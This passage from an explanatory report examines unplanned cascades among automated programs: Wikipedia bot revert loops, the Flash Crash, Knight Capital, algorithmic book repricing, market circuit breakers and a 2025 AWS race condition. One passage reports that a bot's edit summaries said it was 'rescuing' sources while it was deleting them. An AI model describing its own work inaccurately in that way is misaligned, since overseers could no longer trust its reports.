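1. Cyberbot II found a reference with a dead link and deleted part of it.
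2. AnomieBOT detected the broken reference and restored the missing part.
3. The restored reference still had a dead link, so Cyberbot II deleted part of it again.

The bots reverted each other 41 times in four days in the article on the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, about once every two hours and twenty minutes. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before editors alerted Cyberbot II's owner, who switched it off and fixed the bug.

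This was an interaction cascade, since each bot's edits triggered the other's and neither owner wanted the result. Each deletion led to one repair and each repair to one deletion, so the loop gain was 1 and the exchange continued at a steady rate. Like Knight Capital's loss, it also depended on a defective program.

A conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot is closer to the Amazon booksellers' case, because both bots worked as designed. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that gave the page's name twice. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. They exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Nobody noticed for more than two years, probably because both forms look the same to a reader. Mathbot's owner changed the program after another editor pointed out the problem.

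A shorter conflict began in 2009 when an administrator told Cydebot to move articles about Super NES video games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to remove an instruction that made RussBot move them back. RussBot's owner soon noticed and corrected the problem.

Arguments between people could be harder to settle. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects. Other bots kept replacing those links, following Wikipedia's guidelines, but Mathbot's owner thought they were useful. Dozens of editors debated the question for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists. Wikipedia's editors had already discovered and resolved every conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found.

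### What the reverts can show

The Oxford team accurately counted how often one bot restored text that another had changed, but that count is a poor measure of conflict. The team had already limited its claim in 2017 by saying it believed the conflict had ended when Wikidata took over the language links.

Two of its members, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, later went further with colleagues in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), an earlier version of the survey *A new sociology of humans and machines*. They cite the replication and write that these reverts "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict", attributing them instead to routine maintenance or to disagreements between the bots' owners. They also present Wikipedia as an example of successful regulation that still leaves room for many independent bots. When an important anti-vandalism bot went offline, other bots and human editors eventually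 caught up with its work.

The older interpretation still appears in recent work. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) again cite the 2017 study in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* as an example of "persistent conflicts" among bots, and do not mention the replication.

Later work has found the same problem with reverts of other kinds. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four bots' edits to the English Wikipedia in January 2019. Cyberbot I had itself reverted about 97% of its reverted edits, mostly because it updated tables by deleting the contents and writing them again. People often reverted AnomieBOT, but in articles 93% of those reverts also removed a human edit, which was usually the one they objected to. RonBot did malfunction, adding footballers to a category where they did not belong. The project covered only three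 weeks and read small samples. It also offers little evidence about conflict between bots, since most of these reverts involved either a single bot or a person.

Mathbot and Cyberbot II are therefore better evidence than the totals that well-meant programs can come into conflict. A log can show that one program undid another's work, but to identify a conflict, an observer also needs to know whether the second program was responding to the first and whether the owners wanted the outcome. DarknessBot was responding to a rename, and its owner wanted the redirect repaired, whereas Cyberbot II was responding to AnomieBOT's repairs even though its owner wanted the references kept.

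Logs can also hide a real conflict. Cyberbot II still labeled its edits as "rescuing" sources in its edit summaries while it was deleting parts of references.

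## What do the four episodes share, and how fast were they?

In all four episodes, a program kept following its rule after the rule had stopped serving its owner, because the rule took no account of the result. The fund company's sell program responded to trading volume but not to price. Power Peg had lost the counter that detected when an order was complete. The two booksellers' programs used each other's prices and apparently nothing else, and Cyberbot II kept deleting parts of references no matter how often AnomieBOT restored them. The episodes differ in most other ways. The Wikipedia column below covers only the clash between those two bots, because most reverts between bots were routine maintenance.

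| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | Fly book | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and owners | Many programs and owners (15,422 accounts in the E-mini, some of them run by people) | One router on eight servers, one owner | Two programs, two owners | Two bots, two owners |
| Mechanism | Amplifying loops | Runaway program | Amplifying loop | Repeated undoing |
| Start to detection | About 13 minutes, when a circuit breaker reacted | Almost none, as staff saw the positions at the opening | Probably about six weeks, when a customer noticed | At least four days |
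| Detection to stop | At once in the E-mini; about 15 minutes until most shares were back to normal | About 45 minutes | 11 days | Unknown |
| Loss | Almost $1 trillion of market value, briefly | $460 million | No known sale | 396 wasted reverts |
| Undone? | Prices recovered, but many bad trades stood | No, apart from trades in six stocks | Yes, but the price began to climb again | Yes, as AnomieBOT restored the references |

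The $1 trillion and Knight's $460 million are not comparable losses. The $1 trillion was a fall in the total value of all shares at the latest price, and most owners did not sell, so they lost nothing. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and their buyers gained. Knight actually lost its $460 million, so that smaller loss came closer to destroying a company.

### Three mechanisms

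The mechanisms differ in how the damage grows with time. In an amplifying loop, each round multiplies the last. At the same rate of growth, the fly book's price would have risen from $23.7 million to about $255 million in ten more days. The Flash Crash also involved amplifying loops, through trading volume, stop-loss orders and the withdrawal of buyers, but the evidence does not show whether any of them had a gain above 1.

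A runaway program's errors add up rather than multiply. If Power Peg traded at a steady pace, running twice as long would have doubled Knight's unwanted positions and more than doubled its loss.

When two bots undo each other's edits, the edits accumulate but the page only alternates between two versions. Mathbot and FrescoBot exchanged 41 reverts over two and a half years, and the lists looked the same to readers at the end as at the beginning.

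### Speed and attention

Only the two market episodes ran at machine speed. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) report in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a danger and physically react. The E-mini's last 1.2% fall before the pause took half a second, and Knight's router made roughly 1,000 trades every 650 milliseconds.

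Neither episode was that fast from beginning to end. The E-mini fell for 13 minutes. Knight's staff noticed the trouble almost immediately, but they still had to understand it and agree on what to do. Meanwhile, the router added an average of almost $150 million a minute to the firm's positions, or about $740 million over a five-minute discussion.

The booksellers had far more time to react. Their loop repeated once a day, so a seller who checked the listing once a week would have found the price about five times higher each time. The loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot was even slower. Both loops lasted because the owners weren't watching, and in both cases an outsider noticed first.

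The fly book's price rose slowly only because the sellers' software was set to update prices infrequently. At one round every five minutes, about the pace that the makers of many modern repricing tools advertise, the same two rules would have raised the price from $135 to $23.7 million in a little over four hours.

Inattention contributed to the market episodes too. Power Peg had been defective for seven years, nobody acted on Knight's warning emails, and the E-mini's order book had been thinning for hours. Both failures were fast, but the conditions for them developed slowly enough that somebody could have found them.

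### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The best-known theory of such accidents is older than all four episodes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He attributed this to complexity and tight coupling. By complexity he meant that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts.

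A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department can usually wait to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, even if it happens rarely. Extra safety devices may not prevent it, because they add more parts that can interact.

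Knight fits this account best. Several small mistakes combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the technicians' attempt to restore a safe version of the software spread the fault to seven more servers. Perrow also pointed out that managers face a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires fixed procedures that everyone follows at once. Knight's technicians improvised when a fixed instruction to disconnect the router would have worked better.

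The Flash Crash is an example of coupling. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found no single culprit and described how arbitrageurs carried the shock to other markets, causing widespread disruption there "within minutes". FOW reports that by the time the E-mini reached its low, offers to buy SPY had fallen to about a quarter of their morning level. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, reports that between 2:45 and 2:50 the E-mini's adjusted trading volume was eight times that of SPY, which most traders took as a sign that futures were leading shares. Volume alone cannot prove that, but it is consistent with the order in which the two markets fell.

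However, Perrow's accidents begin with failures, while most of the programs in the Flash Crash worked as their owners intended. His theory would have to be extended somewhat to cover a crash that can arise from interactions among parts that are all working properly.

The other two episodes each lack at least one of the two properties. The two multipliers that set a book's price were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Wikipedia's bots interact in complex ways, but the site saves every version of every page, so an error can go uncorrected for months without becoming harder to repair. The large losses came from the tightly coupled systems, as Perrow would expect. This is only weak support for his theory, because anyone who classifies a system after its accident already knows the outcome.

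Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems and rarely had serious accidents. Their cases were air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, treat small errors as warnings, rehearse for failures, and let the person who sees a danger act on it regardless of rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can halt flight operations.

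Knight did few of these things. The SEC concluded that either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the warning emails could have averted the accident. Until July 2012, Knight's written description of its trading controls also left out the desk that had lost $7.5 million by using test data, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. On this evidence the accident was avoidable, which supports the Berkeley researchers' reply over Perrow's fatalism.

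The reply works less well for the Flash Crash, because no organisation was running the market as a whole. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically, as a reliable organisation would want, but together these pauses left the market short of buyers. A market made up of careful firms can therefore still be fragile, and better management within each firm would not necessarily help.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

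If markets are as tightly coupled as the theory suggests, smaller accidents should be common. Johnson and colleagues, working with the founder of the data firm Nanex, searched for them in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least 12 per trading day on average, some as short as 25 milliseconds.

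The shorter events also had a different pattern of sizes. For events longer than a second, the sizes followed a power law, in which an event twice as large is rarer by the same factor at every scale. The fit became worse as the researchers included shorter events. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, the same as the grandmaster's time. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the transition from a market where both people and programs react to an "all-machine phase", in which only programs can.

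One explanation of the events is a model in which traders crowd into the same strategies. Each trader chooses among strategies that respond to the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike and their trades tend to cancel out, but large groups buy or sell at the same moment when traders outnumber strategies.

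With 1,000 traders, the model's formulas give these results:

| Price movements remembered (*m*) | Strategies | Traders per strategy | Typical price swing (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,192 | 0.12 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 31 | 102–144 |

Very fast programs have to be simple, so Johnson and colleagues assume that they use short memories and therefore crowd together. If so, the tiny crashes would be interaction cascades, or at least collisions between similar programs. The model shows that crowding could cause sudden jumps, but the price data do not show who traded, and the researchers say that data on traders' identities may be necessary to rule out other explanations.

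Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. US rules stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. Traders can also use intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange fills immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The trader must send matching orders to any exchange with a better protected price.

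For example, suppose exchanges A and B each show an offer to buy 100 shares at $10.00. Below that, A has only a few small offers, down to $9.90, while B has an offer for 5,000 shares at $9.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 900 shares on A and 100 on B. The order on B fills B's protected offer, which satisfies the rule. The order on A pushes the price there down to $9.90, a fall of 1%, while B's offer for 5,000 shares at $9.99 goes unfilled. One trader's orders can therefore cause a crash without any other program reacting.

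Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four months with especially many crashes. Sweep orders started 67.85% of them. Another 4.64% began when an exchange forwarded part of an ordinary order elsewhere and filled the rest from its own thin book. The remaining 27.51% fitted neither pattern. In one case, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Sweep orders produced the last 57 of the 58 trades in that fall.

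Johnson and colleagues had rejected a regulatory cause because spikes were about as common as crashes, whereas a faulty rule about falling prices should produce mostly crashes. This argument does not rule out the sweep-order explanation, since the rule that protects only the best price applies to both buying and selling.

Later studies favour the simpler account. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), Braun, Fiegen and colleagues found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single market order, which a person could have placed, moved the best price by at least half a per cent. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, so the researchers had to infer each order's effect from jumps in the published prices.

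*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used more precise data for 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. In both years, events clustered just after the market opened and after it closed, when order books are thin. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a shortage of offers explains these events better than a chain of reactions, but they did not have complete order books and do not exclude other causes.

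Programs may still have reacted to one another by withdrawing offers. In 38% of the events Golub and colleagues studied, the best published offer disappeared without anyone trading against it. Some events also occurred together, such as the eight crashes that Braun and colleagues found in the shares of six energy companies within one second on 10 December 2008. One order in one stock cannot explain those crashes, but a single trader selling a group of energy shares could.

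The 18,520 events are therefore poor evidence that interaction cascades happen every day. Most of them look like the start of the Flash Crash as the staff report explained it, with one large order in a thin order book, but without the chain of reactions that followed.

### Similar programs and mismatched rules

Crowding is also central to Tsvetkova and colleagues' comparison of trading programs, Wikipedia's bots and several other mixtures of people and machines. They report that high-frequency traders react to the same public information, so their strategies are less varied than people's and their actions more closely correlated. This correlation can set off cascades, whereas the variety of Wikipedia's bots makes the site more resilient. The researchers therefore recommend that regulators protect variety among machines, and that designers add negative feedback and divide systems into separate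 modules.

The episodes differed partly because of how varied the programs were. During the Flash Crash, many firms had set their programs to stop under similar conditions, and more varied limits would have kept some buyers in the market. But two of the loops arose because the programs were different. If both booksellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have drifted slowly downwards. Mathbot and FrescoBot clashed because they wrote links in different forms, while Xqbot and DarknessBot ran the same code and had no real conflict. Variety makes programs less likely to all make the same move at once, but it also makes it more likely that two reasonable rules will be incompatible.

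### The missing denominator

Tsvetkova and colleagues say they chose their examples to illustrate an idea, not through a systematic search. The four standard episodes weren't chosen systematically either, and became famous because they were spectacular or funny. Two repricing programs that settle on $35 for a book don't attract the attention that a price of $23.7 million does. Nobody has counted the interactions between programs that went well, so the four cases cannot show how often such interactions go wrong.

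Wikipedia's edits are public, so it offers the closest thing to an estimate of how often bots conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* found about two reverts between bots per 1,000 bot edits in the English edition, and *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* found that at most 4% of reverts between bots were genuine conflicts. Together, these figures imply fewer than one conflicting edit per 10,000 bot edits. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different years and sets of editions. Wikipedia also approves its bots in advance, which most markets do not.

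The market studies have no comparable figure. Johnson and colleagues searched for price jumps, not for the large orders that passed without one, and Golub and colleagues deliberately chose months with many crashes. The CFTC and SEC found too few earlier hedges of similar size to give a rate.

Looking only at famous failures can also make failures seem rarer than they are. Eisen thought it "impossible that we stumbled onto the only example" of an upward price spiral. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that about a dozen mini flash crashes still occurred in US shares every day, so common that many traders had stopped tracking them. A loop can go unnoticed for years even on Wikipedia, where anyone can inspect the edits, and trading firms and online sellers publish no such record of what their programs do.

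## What stopped them, and have the safeguards added since then held?

An automatic control stopped the fall in the E-mini, but people had to stop the other three episodes. Exchanges and regulators have since added many more automatic controls. These block share prices like the most absurd ones of 2010, but several safeguards failed in later accidents because they relied on missing or outdated data. Others made the accidents worse by cutting off prices or computing capacity that other systems needed.

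The five-second pause in E-mini trading began quickly because nobody had to diagnose the problem first. Knight's engineers halted their router only after a long search for the fault. One of the booksellers had to notice an absurd price, and Wikipedia's editors had to find Cyberbot II's owner, who switched the bot off. An automatic pause can act within milliseconds because it responds only to the price, but for the same reason it doesn't fix whatever moved the price. The fund company's sell program was still running when E-mini trading resumed.

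### Did the pause end the Flash Crash?

CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with the recovery, saying it gave traders time to supply new offers. The joint staff report and Kirilenko and colleagues take a similar view. The pause interrupted the hot-potato trading and the chain of stop-loss orders. It would have done little to slow the sell program, which followed the previous minute's volume, because five seconds without trading removes only about 8% of a minute's volume if trading is otherwise steady. If the pause worked, it probably did so by bringing back buyers.

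Aldrich and colleagues suggest another explanation in the January 2016 draft of their study. They find that prices kept slipping after trading resumed and turned clearly upward only about 15 seconds later. Late reports of SPY trades had been making the public price feed jump between old and current prices, and these reports stopped for several seconds just as prices turned. If trading programs had withdrawn because they could not tell which price was current, they could now return. In that case, the pause might have helped only indirectly, by causing the firms with late reports to stop trading briefly.

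The draft also links the recovery to a correction at 2:46:18, when the delay reached 90 seconds and firms began to mark the late reports as out of sequence. This was too late to start the recovery, since by the draft's own account prices had turned about half a minute earlier. Berman's finding that most liquidity providers also received prices directly from the exchanges is another reason for doubt. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations "preliminary and tenuous", and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

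They also found that orders for SPY stopped following E-mini prices after the pause and did not resume doing so until about 2:55. Either the connection failed under heavy traffic or traders chose not to rely on it. The pause may therefore have steadied the futures market while leaving the share market without the prices it usually followed.

One afternoon can't settle the question, but pauses like CME's were fairly common. Slides that Hild (2011), a CFTC official, presented to an advisory committee show 77 in 2010, or about one every three trading days. Agricultural contracts had 25, energy 22, currencies 14, share indices 8, metals 6 and interest rates 2. A better test would compare prices after each pause with prices after similar falls that narrowly missed the trigger, but the slides give only the number of pauses.

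Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halting trading in a share helps prevent poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling, though it may not improve trading in the halted share.

The five-second pause may also be too short. In its February 2011 recommendations, the joint CFTC-SEC advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME now also has a control, Velocity Logic, that pauses trading when a price rises or falls by a set number of ticks within a set time. If the main share-index future triggers it, the whole group of share-index futures pauses, as CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains.

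In December 2018 this control paused share-index futures for ten seconds several times in one evening. CME said the pauses had prevented even harder falls (investingLive, *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). During each pause the exchange accepted limit orders but rejected market orders, so it refused some of the orders from trading programs that were selling in small pieces. That gives buyers a chance to catch up, but CME's statement doesn't prove the pauses had this effect, just as its account of 2010 didn't.

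### The rules that followed

US regulators and exchanges introduced or tightened five main controls after the Flash Crash. They act at different points, from the broker's systems to the cancellation of trades after the event.

| Control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | A broker's systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look mistaken in price or size | With a limit of $2 million and $1.9 million already used, an order for $200,000 never reaches the exchange |
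| Limit up-limit down | Each share can trade only within a band around its recent average price | A large company's share with a reference price of $40 can normally trade between $38 and $42 |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close | An index that closed at 1,000 triggers the halt at 930 |
| Ban on stub quotes | Market makers must keep their offers near the best price, within 8% for most large companies | If the best price is $40, an offer to buy must be at least $36.80 |
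| Fixed rules for cancelling trades | In an event that affects many shares, exchanges cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price | If the reference price is $40, a sale at $28 or less is void |

The market access rule lets each broker choose its own limits, so the protection it gives depends on how well the broker chooses them. The rule was already in force when Knight lost $460 million. The cancellation rule improves on the process used in 2010, when exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, so nobody could have known in advance which trades would stand.

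The price bands are the most elaborate of the five controls. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a study for the SEC, describes how they work. Each band is set around a reference price, which starts at the day's opening price and moves to the average price of the past five minutes whenever the two differ by at least 1%. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band extends 5% on either side for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes and near the close. Most other shares have bands twice as wide.

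When a price reaches the edge of its band, trading can continue at that price or inside the band. If the price stays there for more than 15 seconds, every exchange and off-exchange venue stops trading the share for at least five minutes. A $40 share can therefore no longer sell for one cent in normal trading. The rule also prevents what happened in 2010, when the NYSE slowed trading in a share while other exchanges continued.

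The bands limit only how fast a share falls, so a steady decline can go a long way without triggering a pause. If a share drops by 1% a minute, its average over the past five minutes is about 2.5% above the latest price, and the reference price can lag behind that average by about another 1%. The share is therefore at most 3.5% below its reference price and never reaches the 5% limit, even though it loses about 26% in half an hour. The bands allow such declines deliberately, since investors may have good reasons to sell, but a slower cascade could also avoid a pause.

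### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand halts

The new controls faced a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after share prices fell around the world. The E-mini reached its overnight limit of 5% below the previous close, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 until shares opened at 9:30. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC research note, reports that SPY opened down 5.2% and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

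The price bands caused 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Markets Media reports that SEC chair Mary Jo White said some products also appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

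Such discounts usually attract arbitrageurs. If a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share and the fund trades at $90, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the holdings and gain $10. But if 40% of the holdings have not opened or are halted, the market maker can sell only $60 worth and must guess the value of the rest from old prices. If the rest has since lost a quarter of its value, the $10 gain disappears.

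Hedge Fund Alpha reports that many market makers stopped this arbitrage in US share funds because they lacked the data to price the funds and hedge their positions. The rule's designers had expected problems in single shares, such as a typing error or sudden company news, and had not necessarily planned for hundreds of halts at once. Each halt protected investors in one security from a bad price, but it also removed a price that market makers needed for other securities.

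However, the halts cannot have started the trouble. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of funds whose trading volume jumped most were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter whose volume jumped least. Funds that had lost the most waiting offers were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest. As in 2010, heavy selling in a thin order book was part of the cause. A fund's size and the usual depth of its order book did not predict whether it would pause, so investors could not have identified the vulnerable funds by looking for small or thinly traded ones.

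The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered on 24 August because the index it depended on was out of date. The S&P 500 index normally uses prices only from the exchange where each company has its main listing. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so the index still used the previous Friday's closing prices for the rest, which understated the fall. The published index was never down more than 5.2%, while SPY's holdings, at current prices, were down as much as 8%.

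Current prices would have crossed the 7% threshold, triggering a 15-minute halt of the whole market. It is unclear whether this would have helped. A halt at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, and by then SPY had recovered its loss since the opening without a halt. But a halt could also have given the NYSE time to open its remaining shares and market makers the prices they lacked.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

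The market access rule is American, but British regulators also require trading firms to block mistaken orders before they reach an exchange. On 2 May 2022, many such controls failed together at Citigroup in London. A trader meant to sell European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of index units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created an order for $444 billion.

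The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, describes what happened next. One field on the trader's screen should have shown the order's value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute" without checking the other fields, which were correct.

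| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pop-up warnings | The system produced 711 in one list, with only 18 visible at a time, and the trader could continue without reading the rest |
| A $100 million limit on the whole order | The trader could override it, and without price data the warning could not state the order's value |
| Limits that traders could not override | They blocked more than half of the order |
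| Automatic suspensions in the trading program | They suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders, worth $163 billion |
| Staff who monitored alerts | One desk did not pass on 284 alerts, and another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed an unexpected and growing short position, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then. That was 24 times what the trader had intended, but only 0.3% of the mistaken order. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, while the desk responsible for monitoring the orders searched the news for the cause.

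Measured by the amount sold, the controls worked much better than Knight's. According to FCA (2024), an announcement by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, they blocked $255 billion of the order before it reached the trading program, and the suspensions stopped most of the rest. But about $33 billion remained unsuspended, and the program was designed to keep selling for the rest of the day, which left the person who had made the mistake as the last safeguard.

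A hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped it immediately, and Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one for nine years. Citigroup had also loosened another safeguard in March 2020, raising the price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

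### Markets without a common brake

US share trading has one set of price bands for every venue, but currencies have no such system because banks and other firms trade them on many platforms around the world. In the early hours of 7 October 2016, London time, sterling fell by nearly 10% against the dollar within about 40 seconds. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018).

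BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) points to several factors rather than a single cause: the time of day, when few people were trading sterling, stop-loss orders, and sales to hedge options. The hedging could create a positive feedback loop. Suppose a bank has sold insurance against a fall in sterling and protects itself by selling £30 million. If the pound falls, a payout becomes more likely, so the bank may need to increase its total sales to £60 million. Selling another £30 million pushes the pound down further, and other banks with similar contracts must sell too.

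Prices fell in an orderly way at first. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) divides the event into about 15 seconds of falling prices, 30 seconds in which the market barely functioned, and a recovery. Thousands of trades can take place in 15 seconds, and Sinclair argues that firms with detailed price data had time to respond. That was too little time for a person who was asleep or watching another market.

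Sterling recovered without a market-wide pause, so a rapid rebound alone does not show that a pause caused it. This weakens CME's argument about 2010, although CME's pauses also cover currency futures and may have affected part of the sterling market. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) notes that such events had spread to a broader range of markets but had generally been short and without immediate consequences for financial stability.

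Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared mechanism for halting trading either, and they automate a particularly strong form of forced selling. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. For example, a customer who deposits $1,000 can hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall in the price uses up the whole deposit. The exchange automatically sells the position before that happens, which traders call liquidation. The sale pushes the price down and can trigger the liquidation of customers with slightly larger deposits relative to their positions.

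On 10 October 2025, a new trade dispute between the United States and China started such a chain. S&P 500 futures fell more than 2.5%, according to CME Group (2025), well short of the 7% fall that would halt the share market. Cryptocurrency prices fell much further, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Much of this happened after US share trading had closed for the weekend, on cryptocurrency exchanges that never close and that each set their own rules.

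One exchange could not have solved this problem alone. If it had paused, its customers could have sold elsewhere, and arbitrageurs would have lost one of the prices they use to keep exchanges' prices close together. A pause can also let borrowers' losses grow larger than their deposits. If the exchange waits while bitcoin falls 15%, the customer with $1,000 has lost $1,500, and somebody else must cover the missing $500. If the exchanges had paused together, sellers could not have moved from one to another, but borrowers could still have owed more than their deposits when trading resumed. Nobody knows how much a joint pause would have reduced the liquidations.

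### The Amazon Web Services outage

A similar problem arose outside the markets, in a cascade within one company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of the machines to contact. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two automated processes left the DNS entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia empty.

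AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the system can survive the failure of one copy. Two of these copies collided:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began to update the address records. It ran unusually slowly.
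2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them to all the records.
3. Enactor B then started a routine clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, Enactor A reached the main record for DynamoDB and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it but was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted Enactor A's old plan, which was now in use. All the addresses disappeared, and the system was left in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

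Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. It was an interaction cascade, since Enactor B's clean-up destroyed the record only because of what Enactor A had just written. A single exchange did the damage, so it was not a feedback loop. The extra copies of the Enactor were a safeguard, and the accident could not have happened this way with only one.

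Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. More than four fifths of the disruption came after they had repaired the original fault.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record became empty, and programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the record, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers became overloaded |
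| 5:28 a.m. | That system recovered, and a backlog of network updates began to build up elsewhere |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detected that health checks were wrongly removing working equipment |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off the automatic removal |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers could start new virtual servers normally again |

The overload at 2:25 was a positive feedback loop. The management system must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server, and without one AWS can't start new virtual machines there. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew them all at once. AWS reports that with so many to renew, attempts expired before they could finish, and retrying them added more work. Its engineers had no established procedure for this, and recovered by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system to clear the queues.

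The health checks caused trouble in much the same way as the halts of August 2015. AWS uses them to stop sending traffic to broken equipment. That morning, new servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed one check and passed the next. The system kept removing and restoring them, which increased its own workload and delayed other checks. The delays triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service, including working equipment. Customers' connections improved when engineers turned the safeguard off.

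Separation between regions limited the damage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But the regions were not fully independent. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world because a defect made the service check their login details in Virginia. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the outage prompted a debate about spreading services over several regions.

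AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove, and a control that accepts less new work as a queue grows. This negative feedback works against the kind of overload seen at 2:25. By July 2026 AWS had added no later event to its public list of major incidents, but that doesn't establish whether the new limits have prevented one.

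## Could a cascade that nobody planned become a catastrophe?

An unplanned cascade could become a catastrophe, but only under conditions that none of the four episodes combined. The clearest candidate is a nuclear war started by a false alarm in a system designed to retaliate automatically. Most of the other published scenarios also require AI systems that pursue goals, or a society that has already lost much of its ability to repair damage.

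### Processes that outlast their parts

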